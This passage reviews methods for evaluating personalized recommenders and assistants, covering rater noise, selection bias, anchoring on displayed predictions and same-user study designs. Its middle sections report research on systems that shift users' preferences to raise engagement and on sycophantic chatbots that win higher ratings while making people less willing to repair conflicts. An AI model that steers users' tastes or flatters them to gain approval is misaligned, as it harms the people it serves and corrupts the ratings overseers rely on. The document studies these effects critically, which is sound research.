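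In a same-user study, recognizing the person is part of the system's job. To test whether a system suits its present users, researchers should therefore use the same people at a later date, as in the case of the known patient. Testing whether the method will suit newcomers requires people who were absent from training. Little also recommends trying both splits and investigating any gap between them, which is good advice for personalization too. Romanova and colleagues found such a gap in their news experiment, where a user's own history helped the model more with users seen in training than with new ones.

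Little's warning about other shortcuts also applies. Developers cannot distinguish general quality from individual fit however they split the data, so they still need a pooled model or a wrong-user control.

### How well people agree with themselves

Even a perfect split leaves noise in the test judgments. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people the same question twice. Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995), in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, did this with one of the first movie recommenders, in which users emailed ratings from 1 to 10 and got back a list of suggestions. Six weeks later, they asked 100 early users to rate the same titles again, and 22 did. Three of the new sets matched the old ones perfectly and were evidently copies. For the other 19 people, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.83.

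This correlation limits how accurate any recommender can appear. Suppose each rating is the sum of a person's real opinion and a random error. Two ratings of the same movie share the opinion but not the error, so a correlation of 0.83 means that opinions account for 83% of the variance. A recommender that predicted every opinion exactly would have a correlation of 0.91 with a single set of ratings, the square root of 0.83, because only the ratings would contain error. Hill and colleagues' recommender reached 0.62 on held-out ratings, compared with 0.22 for two well-known movie critics. Dividing 0.62 by 0.91 gives a correlation of 0.68 with people's real opinions, so noise explains only a small part of the recommender's shortfall.

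The 0.83 figure is uncertain. It may be too high, because people who volunteer to rate hundreds of movies twice may be unusually careful, and some may have remembered their old ratings. Real changes of opinion over six weeks would have lowered it.

In later experiments, people rated the same movies more than once on a five-star scale. The root-mean-square difference between a person's two ratings of the same movie ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars. Both ratings contain error, so the error in one rating is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. A recommender that predicted people's opinions perfectly would still miss their ratings by that much.

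*Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) suggested that the field might already have reached such a limit, a "magic barrier". New algorithms kept producing an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, about the same as well-tuned older ones. The re-rating experiments suggest that the barrier is lower. If raters' errors follow a normal distribution, their average size is about 0.8 times the root-mean-square figure, or roughly 0.3 to 0.5 stars. Something other than inconsistent ratings must have contributed to the plateau at 0.73.

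Language models have made it possible to run a similar comparison on opinions about politics, religion and family. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, along with a personality test and several economic games. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about one participant and answers in that person's place. Park and colleagues scored these simulations against the participants' first answers. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again, and their agreement with themselves serves as the benchmark:

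| Source of the prediction | Match with first answers, General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% |

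The best simulation without extra training achieved 92% of the participants' own consistency (72.8 / 79.5), but always giving the most common answer would already achieve 75%. The simulation covered 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the most common answer and the participants' consistency, or about two thirds, while the demographic simulation covered hardly any.

The 79.5% is also a benchmark that a simulation could exceed, for the same reason that Hill and colleagues took a square root. Both of a participant's answers contain error, while a perfect simulation would contain none. If all the questions had two options and 11.6% of people's answers were at odds with their settled views, people would agree with themselves 79.5% of the time, and a perfect simulation would match 88.4% of their answers. Many of the real questions have more options, so these figures are only an illustration. Park and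 colleagues make a similar correction for the questions with ordered options, which raises the correlation between simulations and participants from 0.64 to 0.74.

To separate the test from the data the simulations received, the researchers also withheld each participant's answers to the questions under test and dropped questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with one another. Some overlap is unavoidable when people talk about their lives for two hours, and participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews. Being in the same mood for the interview and the first survey could also have helped the simulations match participants' answers, but scoring against the second set of answers did not change how the simulations ranked.

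When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of speaking, the simulations' match with participants fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The useful information was mostly in what people said rather than in their verbal quirks. In the economic games, interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. Noise in participants' choices can't explain this, because the choices were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two occasions.

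### How errors shrink a win rate

The same reasoning works for paired choices. Suppose that a rater's settled preference is for the personalized answer in a share w of comparisons, and that the rater records the wrong choice with probability e. The personalized answer gets a vote in two ways: the rater prefers it and makes no error, or prefers the other answer and makes one. So

observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w

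With w at 70% and e at 0.2, the observed win rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62%. Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more convenient form:

observed win rate − ½ = (1 − 2e)(w − ½)

Errors therefore shrink every lead by the same factor, here 0.6. They can't create a lead or turn a win into a loss, except by chance in a small sample. But a smaller lead is harder to detect, so a study needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1 / 0.6²) to find it with the same confidence.

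A repeat session can be used to estimate the error rate, e. A rater gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times, so the rate of agreement is (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 0.2 corresponds to 68% agreement. If FSPO's participants had been this inconsistent, their 68.2% would correspond to a true win rate of about 80%. The correction is much smaller when the lead is small. With the same error rate, the personalized model's 51% against the pooled model in PRISM-X's final rankings would become 51.7%, and the interval of 49% to 53% would widen to 48.3% to 55%. Noisy ratings may be hiding a modest amount of individual fit, but the correction adds no evidence that it exists.

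The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in every comparison, but people are less consistent when two answers are similar in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people chose between pairs of answers from an assistant with a memory, and could call an answer "much better" or "slightly better". Ten of them repeated their choices three days later without access to the old ones. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

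Leaving out close calls gives a cleaner test, but it then measures only how well a model predicts strong preferences. A model that does this well may be no help in the many cases where a person has no clear preference. Differences between a user's own history and a similar stranger's may often be too subtle to produce a clear preference. Researchers who report a win rate for clear preferences only should therefore also report the share of comparisons they excluded.

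### The best of ten equal answers

Noise in the test judgments makes a system look worse than it is, but noise in the training judgments can make it look much better if the developer uses those judgments both to choose the output and to score it.

Take a system that offers each user ten writing styles and keeps whichever one the user rates highest. Suppose the styles are equally good for everybody, so that ratings differ only through random error, and measure the ratings in standard deviations from the mean. The highest of the ten is below some value x only if all ten are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of that is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that one rating is below x. The slope of this curve, 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹, gives the distribution of the highest rating, with φ as the familiar bell curve. Its average is

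∫ x · 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

The chosen styles score 1.54 standard deviations above average on the ratings used to select them. If the styles don't really differ and users rate their chosen ones again, the expected score is zero, because the new rating errors are independent of the old ones. If the styles do differ, the expected score is 1.54 × r, where r is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences. That would be about 1.28 with an r of 0.83, as in the movie ratings, and about 0.31 with an r of 0.2.

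This error favors personalized systems over pooled ones. A pooled system might choose one style for everyone from the average ratings of 100 users. Averaging makes the noise ten times smaller, so the pooled system's apparent advantage is only 0.15 standard deviations. The personalized system would seem to lead by about 1.4 standard deviations, even though the users have no preferences for it to learn.

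A wrong-user control doesn't help if it reuses the ratings that selected the style. Ana's chosen style scores 1.54 on her old ratings, while Ben's averages zero on them. This gap would look like a large individual fit, but it consists entirely of Ana's rating errors. With fresh ratings, both styles average zero.

FSPO, DITTO and PRISM-X avoided this mistake because participants judged outputs they had not rated before. But developers can still make it when they choose among whole systems. In the debate with Little, Saeb's team pointed out that every adjustment made after looking at the test results weakens the test. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a system, none better than the generic one, and tests each with 50 people who make 11 choices each. If the choices are independent, the standard error of each win rate is about 2.1 points. The best of the ten would then be expected to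 win about 53% of its comparisons, a lead as large as the personalized model's over the pooled one in PRISM-X's first choices. In a new round of comparisons, its expected win rate would be 50%.

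## How exposure changes the preferences that do the scoring

Asking people to rate a movie twice measures their inconsistency only if nothing pushes the second rating in a particular direction. A personalized system can push it, because people often see the system's predictions before giving their own opinion, and months of use may change what they want. Either effect can raise a win rate even if the system has learned nothing more about the person. Researchers have good experimental evidence of small pushes within a single session. They have much less evidence of lasting changes in taste, and some of that evidence comes only from simulated users.

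### Ratings move toward the displayed prediction

MovieLens, a movie recommender run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, predicts how many stars each user would give a movie. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether seeing that prediction changes the user's rating. They asked users to re-rate movies they had rated before. They showed some movies without a prediction and others with a made-up prediction one star above or below the user's old rating.

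When users re-rated items without seeing a prediction, they repeated their old rating about 60% of the time, according to *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a set of lecture slides that summarizes the experiment. They repeated it more often when the prediction shown matched their old rating, and when the researchers had altered the prediction, users' new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions, but they may not notice a real recommender's errors, which are less obvious than deliberate ones.

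These users were rating movies they had watched some time ago, so they may have relied on the prediction because they no longer remembered the movies well. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) removed that possibility by having people rate something they had just watched or read.

In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, but which was really 1.5 or 4.5, chosen at random. Some saw it before the episode and others afterwards. The researchers described the system to some people as an ordinary recommender and to others as an early version whose predictions were tentative.

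| Displayed prediction | Description of the system | Time of display | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Ordinary | Before | 3.48 |
| 4.5 | Ordinary | After | 3.43 |
| 4.5 | Tentative | Before | 3.08 |
| None | – | – | 3.22 |
| 1.5 | Ordinary | After | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | Tentative | Before | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | Ordinary | Before | 2.78 |

With the ordinary description and the prediction shown first, ratings were 0.70 stars (0.71 standard deviations) higher for the high number than for the low number. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they are given and don't adjust far enough from it.

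The gap was nearly as large, at 0.55 stars, when people saw the number after the episode. In that case, the number came too late to change how funny the episode seemed while they watched, so it must have affected how they formed their answer and may not have affected their enjoyment. Anchoring is therefore better evidence that reported preferences can change than that tastes can. Some participants may also have wanted to agree with what the screen called "our recommender system", which would be a demand effect.

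The tentative description cut the gap from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems and is not just a reaction to a number. That is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The 0.45-star drop has a standard error of about 0.35, judging by the published test statistics, so it could be due to chance.

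The second experiment used a real recommender. It took 197 people's ratings of shows they knew, predicted their ratings of shows they hadn't seen, and picked one for each person to watch. One group saw the true prediction, one saw it raised by 1.5 stars, one saw it lowered by 1.5 stars, and one saw no prediction. Relative to the true prediction, ratings in the raised group were 0.52 stars (0.53 standard deviations) higher than those in the lowered group. This was about a sixth of the three-star difference between the predictions the two groups saw.

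The effect was stronger for jokes. In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes, then rated 40 more with predictions displayed. The researchers left ten of these predictions unchanged and raised or lowered the other thirty by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Each one-star change in a prediction moved ratings by 0.35 stars on average. The relationship was nearly linear, so even a small error in a displayed prediction affects ratings roughly in proportion to its size.

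### Why the system then looks more accurate

Developers usually measure a recommender's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the ratings people later give. If people saw the predictions first, the comparison is partly circular. Suppose that Ana moves a third of the way from her own opinion toward whatever number is on the screen:

| Movie | Ana's own opinion | Displayed prediction | Ana's rating |
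|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The predictions differ from Ana's opinions by 1.13 stars on average, but from the ratings she gives by only 0.75. The error has shrunk by a third, although neither the predictions nor her opinions have changed.

A useless system benefits as well. Suppose that the predictions are random numbers with the same spread as Ana's opinions. Each rating is then two thirds opinion and one third random number, and its correlation with the prediction is

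(1/3) / √((2/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.45

A developer who didn't know about the display would conclude that the system had learned a fair amount about Ana.

Both later experiments can test this reasoning, because some people saw unaltered predictions and some ratings were made with no prediction shown. If people converged on the number they saw, displayed predictions should have been closer to the ratings than hidden ones. For jokes they were slightly closer, with a root-mean-square error of 0.99 stars when the prediction was shown and 1.07 when it was not, a reduction of about 7% (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). For television shows the errors were 0.97 and 0.95, so showing the prediction did not reduce the error.

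So the example with Ana exaggerates. Raising or lowering the displayed number moves ratings in the same direction, but doesn't necessarily bring everyone's rating closer to it. A high number may raise most people's ratings by a similar amount, including those of people who would have rated the joke above it anyway. The comparison is rough because the jokes without predictions came last and only some participants rated them, but it suggests that displaying a prediction can distort individual ratings a good deal while adding little to measured accuracy.

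The distorted ratings also go back into the system. If Ana's 2.5 for movie A enters the training data in place of a 2, the next version will overestimate how much Ana likes such movies, display a higher number, and push Ana's ratings up again. Sami notes that a manipulation can partly sustain itself this way.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting the ratings afterwards doesn't work well. This is probably because the effect differs so much between people and items. For the jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues calculated each participant's correlation between the change in the displayed number and the resulting change in the rating. It averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Subtracting the average effect from everyone's ratings would leave the most suggestible people's ratings too close to the displayed number and introduce a new error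 for those who had ignored it.

Preventing the bias is more promising. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied how the display's design affects it in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019). In *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020), Bockstedt told Emory Business that a precise number or percentage makes the bias stronger, while stars without a figure, or a thumbs up or down, make it considerably weaker. The simplest way to prevent the bias is to hide the prediction until the person has given a rating.

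FSPO, DITTO and PRISM-X showed participants no predictions, so anchoring on a number can't explain their results. But a chatbot can make a similar suggestion in words. An assistant that begins "since you prefer short answers, here is the short version" tells the user what to like before they read the answer. The experiments with sitcoms and jokes can't show whether such a remark influences people as much as a number does.

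### Forecasting a change in taste

A number shown next to a joke affects how someone judges it within seconds. A recommender that chooses what someone reads every day could also change their taste, and its developer may profit from the change without having planned it. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people who have them click more predictably. Training a system to maximize long-term engagement therefore rewards it for moving users toward those tastes.

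Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to forecast such changes before a system goes live. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as another list, x. The value of the item to the user is uₜ · x, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Nobody can observe uₜ directly, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects preferences to choices:

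probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x among the items shown) × e^(β uₜ · x)

When β is large, people nearly always choose what they value most. When it is small, they choose almost at random. With this rule, a developer can estimate preferences from ordinary logs:

1. A neural network receives the items a user has seen and the choices the user has made, and outputs an estimate of the user's preferences at the next step.
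2. The rule turns this estimate into a probability for each possible choice.
3. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices users really made.
4. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer has it select some items, simulates the user's choice among them, adds both to the history and returns to step 1.

The developer doesn't have to specify how preferences change, because the network learns this from the histories. But the fourth step soon produces histories that no user has had. The forecast is trustworthy only if the old logs come from recommenders varied enough to resemble the new one.

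A forecast alone can't determine whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They list a few changes that they consider reasonably safe and flag any system whose effects are far from all of them. One "safe shift" is no change at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. Another is whatever change would occur if a recommender selected items at random, which they call a natural preference shift. It approximates life without the recommender, because random selection can't steer anyone deliberately. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

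D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ]

Here xₜ is what the user chose under the system in question, uₜ is what the user prefers by then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what the same user would have preferred under the safe shift. The distance is large when people enjoy things they would otherwise have cared little about.

All the results come from simulated users, because Carroll and colleagues needed to know the true preferences to check their estimates, and no dataset of real people contains them. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each. A user's preference was a direction on a circle, and every user began near 130 degrees. The simulation was based on a model from economics, and its users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the system to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a system could raise engagement by steering users there.

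The network recovered these users' preferences almost as well as a calculation that had access to the true rules of change. Carroll and colleagues then trained several recommenders. One tried to maximize engagement at the next step only, one tried to maximize it over the whole history, and one did the same but with the two safe shifts included in its objective. The table gives each system's total score when different versions of the users' preferences do the scoring:

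| Preferences used for scoring | Next step only | Long-term | Long-term with safe shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system is the best of the three by the preferences users had while using it, and the worst by the preferences they began with. Even the system that looked only one step ahead changed people's preferences somewhat, so short-sighted training does not guarantee against influence. The system in the last column was trained on a reward for exactly these three quantities, so its good scores show only that the penalty can work, not that it penalizes the right thing.

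In practice, a developer would have to rely on the network's estimates of the users. These ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the scores of the manipulative one. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term system on the simulated users themselves, its three scores summed to 6.33, but the network estimated 8.91. When they trained it on the network's imitation of the users, the true sum was 3.36 and the estimate was 7.17, more than twice as high. For the systems with the penalty, the estimates were within about 8% of the true sums. A developer could therefore use the method to compare two designs, but a high estimate for a single design would be weak evidence that its true scores were high.

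Carroll and colleagues also designed their simulation to reward manipulation, which they acknowledge not every real setting does. The experiment is evidence that such preference shifts can be detected and reduced if they occur, but it doesn't measure how often real systems cause them.

### Whose preferences should count, and from when

A same-user study measures the first row of that table, because participants judge with the preferences they have on the day, after any influence the system has had on them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, examines whether another row would be a better choice. Standard methods for training AI systems treat the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes on a person's behalf, as fixed. Carroll and Foote's team let it change in response to what the system does, so they had to decide which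 version should score outcomes.

Two invented users illustrate why this is hard. In January, Ben wants blunt criticism of his drafts. After a year with an assistant that praises everything, he enjoys the praise and finds bluntness rude. Ana has no interest in jazz in January, but she hears some every week because a recommender includes it, and by December she loves it.

- Judging by January's preferences condemns both systems. This protects Ben, but it would also have kept Ana from jazz.
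- Judging by December's preferences approves both, and would approve of any change that was thorough enough.
- Judging each moment by the preferences of that moment looks like a compromise, but it still rewards a system for moving people early toward tastes that are easy to satisfy, since every later moment then counts in its favor. This is how the long-term recommender got its 7.49.

Most people would probably want to treat Ben and Ana differently, but none of these rules does so. Carroll and Foote's team compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. They found that each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that it rules out harmless change. They suspect no simple solution exists.

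Asking people in advance which changes they would accept could rule out good changes as well as bad ones. Ben in January might well refuse to become someone who needs praise. But Ana might also have refused to change, because she thought jazz was boring, and she would have been wrong about what would make her happy.

A team that runs a same-user study doesn't need to solve this problem, but it does need to say which preferences it used. If Ben's assistant gets a win rate of 80% in December, the team should describe this as the preference of people who have used the assistant for a year. PRISM-X participants' stated preferences changed little in two years, but they hadn't been using the tested models during that time, so this stability is weak evidence about how using those models would have affected their preferences.

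### Experiments with repeated use

Randomized experiments on people can establish what simulations can't, but few have lasted longer than a session. In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues report trials with 3,532 people, some of whom talked to an AI repeatedly over a month. The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal activity. They could set the strength of the adjustment, which let them compare doses, as in a drug trial.

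Participants liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but the appeal declined over the month. Meanwhile, signs of attachment and participants' intention to seek AI companionship both grew. Moderate doses were the most appealing. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

Liking and wanting therefore moved in different directions, so the choice of measure matters. A developer who tracked participants' weekly ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation would have seen the system getting worse, while one who counted how many people wanted to come back could have concluded that it was getting better. Neither developer would have learned from these measures that people were no better off.

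*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, found that people changed after much less exposure. In two experiments, 1,604 participants read or received advice about conflicts with others. In one of the experiments, they discussed a conflict from their own life with a live chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

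A same-user study would have recorded only the ratings and counted the sycophantic model as the winner. Participants' view of their conflict changed, but a short experiment can't show whether people acquire a lasting taste for agreement. They may have liked agreement just as much before the experiment. Their willingness to return suggests how a lasting effect could build up, since people would choose more exposure for themselves.

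Other experiments have found much less influence than people feared. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the site recommended a balanced selection to some participants and videos that leaned increasingly to one political side to others. The researchers found no consistent effects on opinions about the policies in the videos, even though the manipulation was heavy-handed.

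These results are compatible with the anchoring experiments. People have usually held their political opinions for years and heard the arguments against them, while someone who has just read a joke for the first time has no opinion to defend. Judging which of two chatbot answers is better is probably more like judging a new joke than like reconsidering a political opinion. But the video experiments were also brief, so they are good evidence against a rapid change in political attitudes but weak evidence about the effects of a year of slanted recommendations.

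### Single messages and accumulated exposure

If personalization works by building up a relationship, a comparison of single answers would miss its effect. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this cumulative effect from the effect of single answers. They recruited 90 people who wanted to be more physically active and asked each to recall five moments from the past week, with details such as mood, location and weather. For every moment, eight versions of a system based on GPT-4o decided whether to send an encouraging message and, if so, wrote one. Only four of the versions had the participant's personality test results. The participants then rated every message.

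Of 3,600 possible messages, the system sent 2,345, or about 26 per person. Because the versions made their own decisions about what to send, the share of messages informed by personality varied between participants, from 40% to 57%. Hofer and colleagues could therefore estimate two things at once:

- whether a participant rated the messages informed by personality higher than the other messages
- whether participants who got a larger share of such messages gave higher ratings overall

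The first comparison found nothing on any of 17 measures, while the second found an association on 14. People with the largest shares rated the messages about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale for being personal, appropriate and professional than people with the smallest shares did. Hofer and colleagues suggest that personality-based messages may work through accumulated exposure, much as people build rapport over many conversations, and say this needs testing over time.

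Accumulated exposure is an unlikely explanation here. With 26 messages per person, a share of 40% is about 10 messages and a share of 57% is about 15. Five extra messages, none detectably better than the rest, would have to raise a participant's opinion of all 26 by almost half a point. The share also covers the whole session, so it includes messages a participant had not yet seen when rating earlier ones.

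The shares weren't randomly assigned, either. They depended on which versions sent a message in the situations a participant described, so participants with high shares may have described different kinds of situations. Hofer and colleagues found only weak correlations (all below 0.15) between the share and the characteristics they had recorded, but they couldn't rule out unrecorded differences. For negative emotions, the raw averages sometimes contradicted the statistical model, which predicted less annoyance and sadness with larger shares. More than 70% of participants gave these emotions the lowest possible rating, so there was hardly any variation to explain.

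Hofer and colleagues also report that between 54% and 81% of the variation in most ratings was between people rather than between messages, which they interpret as a sign that exposure matters. But a mix of lenient and strict raters would produce the same pattern without any exposure effect. The first result is more solid because each participant acted as their own comparison. Adding personality scores to the prompt did not noticeably improve individual messages.

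### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

A better way to measure accumulated exposure comes from advertising. Google wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, teaches them to ignore ads in general. An ordinary experiment can't show this, because if one group sees more ads than another and clicks on a smaller percentage of them, those users may have learned to ignore ads, or the additional ads may be less attractive.

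Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-Term*, describe a solution with three periods:

1. Before the experiment, both groups get the same treatment, which confirms that they behave alike.
2. For some weeks or months, the groups get different treatments.
3. Afterwards, in what they call the post-period, both groups get the same treatment again.

In the post-period, the groups see the same kind of ads, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from what users learned in the second period. Hohnhold and colleagues found that users became less likely to click after seeing many or poor ads, and more likely to click after seeing fewer or better ones. The findings contributed to Google's decision to halve the number of search ads on mobile phones, because users' greater willingness to click would make up for the lost revenue in the long run.

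The same method can separate preference shift from fit. Take an invented experiment in which a developer records everyone's conditioning history, then randomly gives half of the users the personalized assistant for eight weeks and the other half the generic one. Afterwards, all of them compare the two assistants on new questions:

| Assistant used for eight weeks | Later win rate of the personalized assistant |
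|---|---|
| Personalized | 66% |
| Generic | 58% |

A study of only the first group would find that participants preferred the personalized assistant 66% of the time. The second group, which had no previous contact with that assistant, preferred it 58% of the time. The 8-point difference comes from what the groups had previously been using.

For this comparison to work, the personalized assistant must use only the histories from before the eight weeks in both groups. If it kept learning from the first group's conversations, it would fit those users better, and part of the 8 points would come from that. The 8 points also may not all come from a growing taste for personalization, since the second group spent eight weeks getting used to the generic assistant, which may have lowered the 58%.

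Dropout can also distort the comparison. If people who disliked the personalized assistant stopped using it in the third week and skipped the final comparison, the first group's win rate would rise without anybody having changed their mind. The researchers therefore need answers from everyone they assigned, including those who quit. They also have to collect these answers early in the post-period, because users keep learning during it and the groups gradually become alike again.

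Hohnhold and colleagues addressed this last difficulty with a second design. One group of users gets the new treatment every day. Each day, another group, drawn at random from a reserve, gets it for that day only. Both groups see the same thing that day, but only the first has seen it before, so the researchers can follow the learning as it happens. A developer could do the same with an assistant by comparing regular users with first-time users, provided that the regular users were chosen at random.

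### Influence, learning and familiarity

A difference in the post-period means that exposure changed people's judgments, but the change isn't necessarily harmful. Google's users who learned to ignore poor ads had learned something true about the ads. In the invented experiment, the 8 points could come from several kinds of change, some of which a developer would want to encourage.

Ordinary learning gives people useful information. For example, someone who follows a recommendation may discover that Korean thrillers exist and that they are good. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a field experiment on MovieLens in which researchers randomly varied the movies recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of movies they hadn't seen. This let the researchers distinguish whether people watch a recommended movie because they learned it exists or because the recommendation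 changed their beliefs about how much they would like it. They found evidence of both effects.

By this standard, a displayed prediction can be legitimate information before someone watches a movie. Even afterwards, a person who isn't sure what to think might reasonably give some weight to a system that has often been right about them. But in the experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, the changes to the predictions were random and contained no information about anyone's taste. Participants who followed them were making a mistake, even though trusting recommendations might be sensible elsewhere.

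Familiarity can raise ratings by making an assistant more useful to a particular user. After two months, the user knows where the assistant puts the important part of an answer, how to phrase a request and which claims to double-check. The higher rating is accurate, but the gain depends on this user's experience with this assistant, so a newcomer would not get it on the first day. A rival system would also start at a disadvantage in a side-by-side comparison, even if it would be better after the same two months of practice. Evaluators can test for this effect by giving people time with both systems before they choose.

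Influence is harmful when it leads people to judgments they would reject if they understood how they had formed them, or when it makes them worse off. The participants who became more certain they were right about a conflict are a likely example, because the model agreed with them regardless of the facts. The month-long trials come close to being another, since attachment grew without any measurable benefit.

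Researchers can test for the first kind of harm by explaining to people what the system did and asking them to judge again. If Ana learned that a recommender had deliberately added jazz to her playlists, she would probably not mind and keep listening. If Ben learned that his assistant had praised every draft regardless of quality, he might want the blunt version back. The test is imperfect, because a year of praise may also have changed how Ben reacts to the explanation. Researchers can also use measures that don't depend on Ben's opinion, such as whether editors who don't know about the assistant think his drafts have improved.

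## Strangers and simulated users as substitute judges

Editors who have never used Ben's assistant can judge his drafts without having spent a year being praised by it. Developers could also have outsiders judge personalized answers, by hiring people or having a language model play the user. Outsiders supplied none of the data, so no answer will mention their hometown or job, and they haven't spent months getting used to the system. Personal details in an answer may still reveal to them what the study is about.

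Outsiders have to guess what the user likes, so when they reject a personalized answer, either the answer or their guess may be wrong.

### How well strangers guess

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call a judgment first-person if it comes from the person the output is meant for, and third-person if someone else infers it from a description. To test third-person judgments, they took 300 survey questions that Americans had already answered and showed each one to three people on Prolific, along with a profile of the respondent. The majority's guess was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4's was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

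GPT-4 did better on pairs of chatbot answers from PRISM, where it picked the person's preferred answer in 72.8% of cases. The details in the profile helped, since accuracy was only about 59% when the profile gave just the person's location. But profiles often lack the relevant information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, hardly helps predict what they like to drink.

Dong and colleagues suggest trusting a model judge only when it reports high confidence. GPT-4 was right on 90% of the 120 PRISM pairs where it reported confidence of at least 80 out of 100, but that threshold excluded 88% of the pairs. The high-confidence pairs may also be the ones where one answer obviously echoes the profile. In another of their datasets, where one of the two texts openly revealed the person's traits, GPT-4 was right 94.6% of the time. A judge that is reliable only when the match is obvious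 will miss subtler kinds of fit.

Strangers also disagree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each pair of dialogues and decided which system the user would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. They agreed 47.4% of the time, compared with about 35% by chance. This limits how accurate they can be. When two annotators give different answers, at most one is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed

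47.4% + ½ × 52.6% = 73.7%

It is probably well below that, because annotators can also agree on a wrong answer. The task is also tiring. Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared answers about code from the viewpoint of an assigned persona. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and some skimmed the longest answers. They agreed only 40% of the time on personalized prompts, though the sample was tiny.

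### Who judged the answers in "Re-Centering Humans"

Zhang and colleagues hired three annotators from Prolific, who saw no benefit from personalization in 54.6% of cases. The 47 users, whose conversations came from the public archive WildChat, took no part. The questions came from a separate collection of prompts, not from these users.

Five language models answered each question twice, once without information about the user and once with the facts that most annotators considered relevant. The annotators compared the two answers on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral. The 54.6% figure counts every rating of 3 or below, so it includes both ties and losses. Even the best models averaged only slightly above 3.

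All the model judges gave the personalized answers higher scores than the annotators did. One reason is that several of them scored answers higher for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators' scores for answers that did and didn't do this differed by only 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such answers down by 0.39 points.

The best model judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings. This is weak evidence against the model, because the annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.325 with one another. A more serious problem is that every model judge gave higher scores than the annotators did, which random disagreement among annotators would not explain.

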